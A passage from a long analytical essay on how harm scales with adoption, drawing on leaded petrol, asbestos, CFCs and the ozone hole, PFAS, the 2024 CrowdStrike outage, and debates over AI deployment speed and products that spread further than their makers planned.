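The author concluded that 5.5 million was "big, but not implausible". But the check is weak, because it scales up a small effect fifty-fold by assuming the relationship is linear, and the 0.1 micrograms is a guess based on an assumed distribution of blood lead.

IHME's estimates have since risen. Preliminary work for the next edition of its study gave 1.57 million deaths a year. *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*, in Air Quality News, describes a later IHME-led study that gave 3.5 million for 2023. Its researchers estimated the lead in people's bones, which builds up over a lifetime, whereas lead in blood mostly reflects the past month or so. Compared with people at pre-industrial levels, the risk of cardiovascular death was 16% higher at 10 micrograms per gram of bone and 41% higher at 25 micrograms. The data came from 42,000 American adults,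 so Harrison's objection still applies.

The WHO now also cites a figure of more than 3.5 million deaths a year, according to Global Issues' *WHO urges faster action to end lead exposure* (2026). This figure may well come from the same study, so it adds little independent support. Still, the institute whose researcher doubted the figure of 5.5 million has since published an estimate almost two-thirds as high.

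### Whether lead or asbestos reached the threshold

An annual death toll already combines the number of units with the harm per unit, so only the time is left to work out.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Years needed to reach 1.245 billion |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, through blood pressure only (2019) | 850,000 | 1,460 |
| IHME, preliminary | 1.57 million | 790 |
| IHME, from lead in bone (2023) | 3.5 million | 360 |
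| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2019) | 5.455 million | 230 |

If lead had killed 5.455 million people in each of the past hundred years, the total would be about 545 million, less than half the threshold. The real total must be well below that, because for most of the century the population was smaller and lead was still building up in people's bodies. Some of the deaths come from paint, pipes and batteries.

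It isn't obvious which year's population to use for a harm this slow. The world had about four billion people in 1975, and 15% of that is 600 million, so the exaggerated total comes close to the threshold for that year. But heart disease mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life than the average victim of a war or an epidemic. Lead probably missed the threshold by a factor of several, while accidental chemical releases of the kind that bad laboratory advice might cause miss it by a factor of thousands.

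Lead is further from the threshold for output. Chen and colleagues estimated the blood lead of everyone under 20 in each country and converted it into lost IQ points, then into lost earnings. The loss came to $3.4 trillion a year, just over 2% of world output, with a range of $780 billion to $4.9 trillion under other assumptions. People under 20 are about a third of the population, so the total would be only about 6% if everyone older had lost as much. Even the worst-affected country loses 29.7% of lifetime earnings.

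Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put the combined cost of early deaths and lost IQ at $6.0 trillion, or 6.9% of world output in 2019, according to MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden*. Most of that is the monetary value assigned to the lives lost, rather than lost production.

Asbestos fell much further short of the threshold. The WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work, and at that rate it would take about 6,000 years to get there. Asbestos mainly harms people who breathe its fibres close to where it is mined, cut or disturbed, so it never reached half of humanity as petrol fumes did.

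Harm from both materials can continue long after people stop using them. Cancers from asbestos usually appear decades after exposure. Britain banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999, and twenty years later mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, was still killing more than 2,000 people there each year. Lead in bone peaked around 2001, long after rich countries had begun to phase out leaded petrol. Past use of leaded petrol accounts for about 30% to 40% of the lead in London's air today, because wind and traffic stir up contaminated soil.

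### Why buyers did not notice

Motorists could hear within minutes that leaded petrol had stopped their engines knocking. But the lead often harmed other people's children, and low-level exposure usually causes no symptoms at first. Permanent damage may appear only years later.

The damage was also too small to see in any one person. Leonardo Trasande of New York University points out in *Lead-Based Decorative Paints* that a parent doesn't notice when a child loses one IQ point, but the same loss in 100,000 children matters to an economy. He and his colleagues estimated that each lost point costs a child about 2% of lifetime earnings. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put the average loss in poorer countries at 5.9 points, which at that rate would cost a child nearly 12% of lifetime earnings.

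Almost every child had been exposed to lead, so a family could not simply compare its children with unexposed ones. Preindustrial people had an estimated 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American officials now intervene when a child has 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, more than 200 times that amount. In 1976, a child with 3.5 micrograms would have had one of the lowest readings in the country.

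Harm is also harder to trace when it takes the form of a common illness. A heart attack caused by lead looks like any other. Doctors could trace mesothelioma to asbestos more easily because the disease is rare and has few other causes. UVA Today's *Generation X Is in the Bullseye for Lead Exposure* (2025) reports that a University of Virginia researcher attributes 151 million cases of mental disorder to lead. A doctor treating any one of those patients could not have told that lead was responsible.

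### Slow adoption as a safeguard

If harm depends on adoption, slow adoption should give people time to find problems. This is part of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, through ordinary human institutions.

Their central point is that capability is distinct from deployment. A laboratory first invents a method, companies then build products with it, and people adopt those products and gradually change how they work. In his slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method and AI code editors as an example of a product. He stresses that the gap between the two is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. In terms of the identity, a better model does no harm through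 adoption until somebody uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption in safety-critical fields such as medicine lags decades behind what the technology can do, because regulators and organisations change slowly. Meanwhile, those who deploy a system can test it, restrict what it controls, or withdraw it.

This argument works well for failures that appear quickly. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic program on a few wards can drop it after a month of bad results. The argument is much weaker for delayed harm. Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world, but the slow pace protected nobody because the damage stayed hidden for even longer. Petrol also did not count as a safety-critical product, and motorists bought it with far less scrutiny than a hospital gives a new device.

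Many AI tools are consumer products of this kind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, almost a tenth of humanity, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since asking a chatbot for a recipe is different from letting it run a power station, but it shows that a product can gain a very large number of users before anyone has studied its long-term effects. The number of users alone isn't enough, though, because a tool used by 800 million people for ten years would have to cause one death a year for every six or seven of them to reach the threshold.

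One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The objection is logically sound, because effects that begin slowly can later speed up. A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Those tools have already spread, so their slow adoption elsewhere is no reason to leave them unregulated.

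### Products that spread further than their makers planned

Pre-release testing is meant to catch hazards that would do more harm as more people adopt the product, but testers plan for the number of users they expect. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, has a category called "bigger than expected" for technology whose creators did not expect it to have a major impact at all.

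In one hypothetical story, a company builds a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. Users in a six-month trial say it helps them and almost never regret using it. The company then releases a free offline version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often tells them to get some distance from what is stressing them. A single user would normally forget the idea, but now whole groups of friends get the same advice at once, and together they leave their jobs or drop out of college. The trial missed this because it did not recruit groups of friends.

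In this scenario, the harm per user rises with the number of users. If it rises in proportion, doubling the number of users quadruples the total harm. Suppose a trial has 1,000 users and the released product has 100 million. A yearly risk of one in ten million per user, which no trial of that size could detect, becomes one in a hundred after release.

The harm in the story is still far below Bostrom's threshold. People in their twenties make up roughly a fifth of the world's workforce, so if half of them stopped working entirely, output would fall by about a tenth. Because the story is fiction, it also provides no evidence about how often such surprises happen. The makers of leaded petrol hoped to sell it to every motorist, so it fits better in a different category, which Critch and Russell call "worse than expected". This category covers products that people intended to have a large effect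 and whose effect turns out to be harmful.

One proposal is to make AI systems sensitive to scale. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch does no harm, but a million copies that each send someone there would ruin the park. Each copy would therefore need an estimate of how many others are running, and would have to act more cautiously as that number grows. This could work for a service that a company runs on its own computers, but the free chatbot in the story works offline, so its copies could not count each other.

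### Replication by proxy

When a design is free to copy, adoption can grow as self-replication does, with people doing the copying. This might be called replication by proxy. Growth depends on how many new users each user brings in, which epidemiologists would call the reproduction number, *R*. One initial user leads to *R*ⁿ new users in round *n*.

Suppose each new user of a free program shows it to three friends in the first month, and half of them install it. Then *R* is 1.5. Starting from one user, new installations would pass a billion a month after a little over four years if users could always find friends who didn't have the program yet. Now suppose news breaks that the program is dangerous, and only one friend in six still installs it. *R* falls to 0.5. If a million people installed the program in the month before the news, half a million more will install it in the next month and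 a quarter of a million in the month after that. In all, about a million more people will install it before it stops spreading. Bad publicity would not lower the *R* of a computer worm in this way, because a worm spreads without anyone choosing to install it.

People still decide whether to make each copy, but they may hardly think about it. Somebody who spends ten seconds on a free download is unlikely to look into its long-term effects.

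Software spreads this way more easily than physical products such as Wentworth's fusion generator, because a program can be used as soon as it is downloaded. Each generator takes parts and labour to build, even if the plans are free.

Free copying also makes a harmful product harder to withdraw. Governments ended the use of leaded petrol by regulating refineries and fuel sellers, without having to persuade each driver. A program that anyone can copy has no similar group of suppliers to regulate. Its makers can publish a corrected version, but they can't force people to install it, and others may have modified the old one and passed it on.

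### Adopters who know about the harm and carry on

Publicity can stop a harmful product only if people have a reason to give it up. They lack one in what Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, where a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect devastates civilization. It arises in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which, among other things, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.

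People can understand that a product leaves everyone worse off and still keep buying it. Suppose a certain fuel is worth $500 a year to each user, and each person's use does $2,000 of damage a year, spread evenly over 8.3 billion people. If everyone uses it, everyone gains $500 and loses $2,000. But a person who stops alone gives up $500 and saves themselves far less than a cent.

Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy harder to develop. In one variant, the gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. This variant begins as an unintended hazard and becomes a problem of incentives once people discover it, when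 the gases are already in the air. He adds that a true threat to civilization might also require that people can't cool the planet artificially.

People who profit from a harmful product can make the harm worse by resisting regulation. Critch and Russell observe that the fossil fuel industry is very difficult to shut down or even regulate because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries, and that tobacco companies resisted in a similar way for years.

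A Type-2b vulnerability is consistent with the claim that harm becomes large through adoption, since Bostrom says that global warming is a problem only because so many people drive cars or cut down trees. But it undermines the conclusion that people will stop once they see the harm. They may need a law or a treaty to make them stop, depending partly on where the damage falls. Lead from exhaust does much of its harm near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit itself, whereas a country that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Governments have occasionally dealt with this harder kind of problem, as when they phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

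Lead is still heavily used, long after its dangers became common knowledge. Chen and colleagues put current production at about 16 million tonnes a year, most of it for batteries. They cite estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 informal recycling sites in poorer countries affect 6 million to 16.8 million people. Recyclers earn a living from this work, but their neighbours breathe and swallow the dust it produces. Global Issues reported in October 2026 that fewer than half of all countries have confirmed legally binding controls on lead paint.

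Bangladesh had more success with turmeric. Sellers had coloured the spice with lead chromate, which raised its lead content to up to 500 times the national limit. After researchers exposed the practice, a nationwide campaign of food testing and public education removed the contaminated turmeric from the market.

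## Harm that spreads through air, water and chemistry

Bangladesh could get lead out of its turmeric because the lead stayed in the spice, where inspectors could find it. Other substances leave the product and reach people who never bought it, a route that Avin and colleagues call natural dispersal. The best-documented case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that thinned the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

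### How long a substance lasts and how far it travels

If people release *E* tonnes of a gas every year, and the average molecule lasts *τ* years before something breaks it down, the amount in the air eventually levels off at

*M* = *Eτ*

because by then as much breaks down each year as people add. If they stop, the fraction still there after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*). For a release of a million tonnes a year, the lifetime makes an enormous difference:

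| Lifetime of the gas | Amount in the air once it levels off | Share left ten years after releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 27,000 tonnes | none |
| 1 year | 1 million tonnes | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 10 million tonnes | 37% |
| 100 years | 100 million tonnes | 90% |

CFC-12, for decades the usual coolant in refrigerators, has an atmospheric lifetime of about a century. The amount in the air never came near the 100 million tonnes in the last row, because it takes several lifetimes to level off, but the last column still applies. Buyers who give up such a product bring *E* down to zero but do not affect the gas already in the air.

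Pollutants that last longer also have more time to spread. Winds mix the air around one hemisphere in a month or two and between the hemispheres in about a year, so a gas that lasts for decades ends up at nearly the same concentration everywhere. The dust from leaded petrol settled within days or weeks, which is why so much of it stayed near roads.

Water spreads pollutants more slowly than air, but living things can concentrate what it carries. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily liquids that manufacturers once put into electrical equipment. They build up in fat, so an animal near the top of a food chain takes in PCBs that have accumulated at each level below it. If the concentration rises tenfold at each step, four steps multiply it by 10,000. In the late 1980s, researchers found about five times as much PCBs in the breast milk of Inuit women in Arctic Quebec as in that of women in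 southern Quebec. The Inuit had bought little of the electrical equipment but were exposed to PCBs through the seals and whales they ate.

A poisonous gas that doesn't build up in food normally becomes harmless as it disperses. At their peak, the two main CFCs together made up less than one in every billion molecules of air, far too little to hurt anyone who breathed it. They still did global damage because their chlorine destroys ozone at high altitude.

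### Why engineers chose CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors set out to find a coolant that was neither toxic nor flammable, and they chose CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). Midgley, who had earlier found that tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking, demonstrated the gas to other chemists by inhaling it and blowing out a candle with it.

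Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in air conditioners, spray cans and foams. The gases worked as their designers intended because they react with almost nothing, so they didn't corrode pipes, catch fire or spoil the contents of cans.

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They barely dissolve in rain, and sunlight near the ground can't split them because the ozone layer has already absorbed the ultraviolet light that could. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that CFCs circulate in the lower air for decades and break apart only in the upper stratosphere, above most of the ozone. Their stability made them both useful and dangerous, so a less stable compound would have been safer but would have worked less well as a coolant.

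In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock measured a CFC in air over the Atlantic and concluded that most of what industry had ever made was still in the atmosphere. He wrote in 1973 that this posed no conceivable hazard, which was true as far as breathing the gas was concerned.

### What one chlorine atom can do

High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule:

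CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The free atom then goes through two reactions, the second of which needs one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight produces at that height:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these reactions turn one ozone molecule (O₃) and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂). The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, which makes it a catalyst. It spends much of its time in compounds that don't destroy ozone, mainly hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), but it keeps returning to the cycle until it drifts down and rain washes it out.

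By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the reactions for good. This implies that its chance of leaving is about one in 100,000 per round, because the average number of rounds is one divided by that chance.

The ozone layer weighs about three billion tonnes, and at the peak of production companies made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. If each chlorine atom in a million tonnes of CFC-12 destroyed one ozone molecule, the loss would be 0.8 million tonnes. Sunlight would replace that in a few minutes, since it makes several hundred million tonnes of ozone a day. If each atom instead destroyed 100,000 molecules, the loss would be about 80 billion tonnes, more than 25 times the weight of the layer. Sunlight keeps making ozone during the many decades over which the chlorine destroys it, so the ozone does not run out but settles at a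 lower level.

Catalysis therefore resembles replication in that a small release has a very large effect. But after 100,000 cycles there is still only one chlorine atom, so the damage each tonne can do is limited, and total damage can't keep doubling unless people keep doubling production.

### From a prediction to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, identified this danger theoretically. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls sending an early copy of their first article to Paul Crutzen, a Dutch ozone expert, who invited him to lecture in Stockholm in April 1974. The article appeared in *Nature* that June. A few countries, including the United States, banned most CFC spray cans a few years later.

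Molina and Rowland were right about the cause of ozone loss but wrong about where the worst damage would be. They expected a gradual loss about 40 kilometres up, and estimates of its size kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 and at 2 to 4% in 1984.

A year later, British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that ozone above their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Satellites then showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units and count anything below 220 as part of the "hole". According to NASA, the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 in 1979 to 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

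Nobody had foreseen this because it depends on ice. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds cuts off the polar air, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into free chlorine atoms. Single oxygen atoms are scarce at this lower altitude, so the original cycle hardly runs. Instead, two ClO molecules join, light breaks the pair apart, and both chlorine atoms are free again. Because two ClO molecules have to meet, doubling the amount of ClO quadruples the rate of this step. Damage of this kind grows faster than use of the product, and it can stay too small to notice for years and then increase abruptly.

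Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required cuts in production, and later amendments required a phase-out. Every country has since ratified it, and by 2022 the world had stopped nearly 99% of its use of the banned substances. Global average ozone loss peaked at about 5% in the early 1990s.

### How the recovery is going

Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trept*. It also cites the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, which projected that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In November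 2026, NASA put the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, against a 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex, the ring of winds around the Antarctic, was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

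Old products still release gases that are now illegal to sell. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) identifies building insulation and landfills as sources.

Emissions also come from chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride. Negotiators exempted this use from the treaty because they expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. If the leak rate was 0.5% in 2000, emissions from this source are now about 19 times as high. The study estimates that they could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, to about 2073.

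That date probably differs from the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment because it marks the return of chlorine and bromine to their 1980 levels, while 2040 marks the return of ozone itself. Ozone can recover sooner because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. These emissions come from a limited number of chemical plants rather than from households choosing to buy the gas.

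### A simulated world without the treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the ozone layer with a computer model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. They assumed that no government ever acted and that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year.

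In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses last all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live.

Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing by 2058. The changed circulation makes tropical air rise faster, which cools it. Once the air is cold enough, the same kind of surface reactions begin as over Antarctica. Measurements of that region alone would have shown no loss for decades before the collapse, which takes about five years.

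Growth of 3% a year was modest by the standards of the 1960s, when CFC production rose much faster. But it multiplies production by ten between 1987 and 2065, and in the simulation the use of these substances keeps growing even as the ozone disappears. People would probably have cut back long before then, even without a treaty, so the simulation is a poor forecast, though it is a good test of what the chemistry can do.

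It is also unclear whether this world would have crossed Bostrom's threshold. Skin cancer now kills about 130,000 people a year. Even if the extra ultraviolet light multiplied that by ten, skin cancer would take more than 900 years to kill 1.245 billion people. Harm on that scale would have had to come through food, since ultraviolet light also damages crops and the plankton at the bottom of marine food chains. Newman and colleagues modelled the atmosphere but did not estimate harvests. Farmers have never experienced anything close to the loss of two-thirds of the ozone layer, so a collapse in food production can't be ruled out, but nobody has shown that it would have happened.

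### Bromine, and how much was luck

Bromine destroys ozone by similar reactions, and atom for atom it is roughly 60 times as effective as chlorine, because its compounds are less stable and don't hold it in inactive form for long. Crutzen argued in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He judged that humanity had been extremely lucky, because nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine might do in the stratosphere before 1974.

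The argument depends on which bromine compound industry would have picked. The direct counterpart of CFC-12, with bromine in place of both chlorine atoms, breaks up in ordinary sunlight within about three years, so most of it never reaches the ozone layer. By current estimates, a tonne of it does less than twice the damage of a tonne of CFC-11, the other main CFC. Halon-1301 (CBrF₃) is far worse, because it lasts for more than half a century. The Montreal Protocol counts one tonne of it as ten tonnes of CFC-12. Firms did sell halon-1301, for fire extinguishers and some low-temperature refrigerators.

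If halon-1301 had been used instead of CFCs, its use might have grown by 10% a year, roughly as CFC use did after the Second World War. At that rate, use grows tenfold in 24 years, so the damage scientists discovered in 1985 would have been there by about 1961. Lovelock had invented his detector only in 1957, and regular ozone measurements at Halley were just beginning. This rough date supports Crutzen's fear that the harm could have occurred before scientists were equipped to recognize it.

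Industry had reason to prefer chlorine, because seawater contains almost 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight, and bromine costs more. That reason had nothing to do with ozone, so it was luck that the cheaper element was also the milder one. In this rough calculation, that luck made a difference of about a quarter of a century.

The treaty also benefited from some political luck, because a small number of large companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it has.

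But the 1974 warning came more from preparation than from luck. Crutzen and others had been studying ozone chemistry for several years, partly because of worries about exhaust from supersonic aircraft, and Molina and Rowland could build on that work. By 1985, Halley had almost thirty years of measurements because someone had kept funding routine observations with no particular danger in mind.

### Three conditions for a planetary threat

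In 2009, a group of scientists proposed "planetary boundaries", limits within which humanity can safely go on changing the Earth. One of these concerned chemical pollution, without a clear definition. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there must be many chemical boundaries, some of them still undiscovered. A chemical threatens an undiscovered one only if it meets three conditions at the same time:

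1. It has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth system process.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is a problem on a global scale.
3. The effect is hard to reverse.

Each condition removes one way to prevent a catastrophe. If people know about the effect, they can avoid the chemical. If the damage first appears in one valley, the rest of the world gets a warning. If the damage fades quickly, people can end it by no longer using the chemical.

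In 1973, CFCs met the first and third conditions. They met the second only partly, because Molina and Rowland identified the danger before anyone had measured damage. By then CFCs had already spread around the world, and the first damage anyone observed covered a continent.

MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) tried to turn these conditions into a screening method in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*. They worked out scenarios in which a chemical would meet each condition, and used them to draw up profiles of the kinds of effect and exposure to look for. Exposure is easier to assess, because a chemist can estimate from a molecule's structure how long it will last and whether it will evaporate or dissolve. A compound that persists for decades and spreads evenly leaves no badly polluted place where harm would appear first, so it fits the second condition, and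 its persistence helps it meet the third.

Chemicals are hard to screen for the first condition, since no one can test for an effect that no one has thought of. MacLeod and colleagues recommended ranking chemicals by exposure and monitoring the natural processes on which life depends, in the hope of catching a disturbance early. Ranking by exposure would have put CFCs near the top of the list in 1960 without any knowledge of their effect on ozone. It would also have listed many harmless compounds, and a regulator who acted on exposure alone would have banned some very useful ones.

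Regulators normally assess one substance and one use at a time. In a Stockholm Environment Institute article, Linn Persson says that current risk assessments do not analyze chemical pollution at the global level. Industry also brings new chemicals to market faster than authorities can study them.

### PFAS as a present candidate

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are thousands of synthetic compounds with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. Manufacturers use them in waterproof clothing, non-stick pans and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down in nature.

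One of the smallest, trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), is directly connected to the ozone story. After the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners with a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine. But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut them too. Many new cars now use HFO-1234yf, which lasts only about two weeks in the air. Engineers had fixed each problem they knew about, but the new gas breaks down almost entirely into TFA, a very long-lived acid. Each tonne of gas produces about one tonne of TFA, which rain carries into rivers, groundwater and crops.

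TFA clearly meets the third condition. No known natural process destroys a significant amount of it, and filtering it out of the world's water is impractical.

TFA probably meets the second as well. Many older PFAS gave local warnings, because people who lived near factories had far more in their blood than anybody else, and researchers could look for diseases among them. TFA falls with the rain over whole continents, so although concentrations vary, polluted and clean places differ less. If it turned out to disturb something important, the exposure would already be global.

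The evidence for the first condition is weak. The known harms of PFAS, such as raised cholesterol and weaker responses to vaccines, affect the bodies of people and animals. In 2025, Germany proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, based on animal experiments at doses far above what people now take in. A danger to unborn children would be serious, but it is different from the breakdown of a process like ozone formation. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued in 2024 that TFA qualifies as a planetary boundary threat because its irreversible build-up could disrupt such a process, but they did not identify a disruption that is already happening.

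KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaigners told the treaty's 2026 meeting that PFAS pollution linked to refrigerants was an emerging threat. They also cited researchers' discovery of PFAS in the water, sediment and plants of the Nairobi River. Such findings confirm that the compounds have spread but don't show whether they have a planetary effect. PFAS therefore meet two of the three conditions, as CFCs did in 1973. This is a good reason to release less PFAS, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is coming.

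### How much adoption this route needs

In 1987 the world was using a million tonnes of CFCs a year, or about 200 grams for each of its five billion people. Industrialised countries, with roughly a quarter of the population, used well over four-fifths of the total. Most people had hardly used products made with CFCs but lived under the same thinning ozone layer.

This counts against the adoption thesis in its substantive form, because the people at risk were mostly not the buyers and the damage will outlast the purchases by some eighty years. Part of the thesis still holds, since chlorine in the stratosphere rose as long as purchases grew and peaked about a decade after they began to fall. Even the limited damage that occurred took hundreds of millions of refrigerators and billions of spray cans, and the simulated disaster assumes ten times as much production.

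To support the independence thesis, a substance would have to do more damage per tonne than CFC-12. If it does *k* times as much, then 1,000,000/*k* tonnes a year will match the damage from CFC production at its peak. For halon-1301, with *k* = 10, that is 100,000 tonnes a year, or 20 grams per person in 1987, which a few large industries could use without consumers using any. With *k* = 1,000, it would be 1,000 tonnes a year, which a single factory could make for some specialised purpose. Chemists know of no substance that comes close to *k* = 1,000 for ozone. Such a substance would need to survive the journey to the stratosphere and then release something far more destructive than bromine, and the chlorine and bromine cycles are among the fastest known.

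## Harm that spreads through shared software, shared design tools and networks

Faulty files and power failures spread through connections people have already built, so a faulty file can reach millions of computers in an hour and a power failure can cross a country in seconds. By contrast, chlorine from a spray can takes years to reach the ozone layer.

Two mechanisms can make many units fail together. In a common-cause failure, the units share a flaw, a supplier or a design method, as when a factory cuts the same key for every lock it sells. In a cascade, each failure triggers the next. Neither requires self-replication, but they call for different defences. Enough separation between units will stop a cascade, but locks that share a key are equally easy to open wherever they are, so only a variety of locks would help.

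### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon program watches business computers for signs of an attack. Falcon works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for, to keep up with new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024.

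CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon supplied 20 pieces of data for pattern matching, but one pattern in the new file needed a 21st. Falcon tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, in memory it could not validly read, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had been there since February, and CrowdStrike's several layers of checks all missed it. Every earlier pattern of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read that field. The automated tests used the same setting, so they missed it too. Another program checked each new file before release, but it relied on a definition that listed 21 inputs, so it passed the file.

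Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, according to a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024). That was 78 minutes after its release, so it affected an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which copied itself, infected roughly 200,000 to 300,000 computers over several days.

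Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. Machines that had already crashed often crashed again on restarting, because Falcon loads early in the start-up, before they could fetch a correction. According to GeekWire, the remedy was to start the computer in safe mode, which runs only essential programs, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 1.4 million hours, or nearly 800 working years. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level.

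In this case, adoption came long before the harm. Motorists could refuse leaded petrol each time they bought fuel, but Falcon's customers had decided only once, when they installed a program that updates itself. After that, CrowdStrike alone decided to release the file, and no customer had to approve it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call this leverage, because one decision affected millions of machines. The case only partly fits the adoption thesis. The file could reach only existing customers' machines, but those customers could not stop the harm by choosing differently once they saw it.

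A staged release would have given people some chances to stop the faulty file before it reached every machine. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, the company introduced staged releases for these files and let customers choose when to receive them.

Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so halving it for a decade would take some 28 outages this size every day. The worldwide loss was certainly larger, but even if it was ten times as large, halving output would still take almost three such outages a day.

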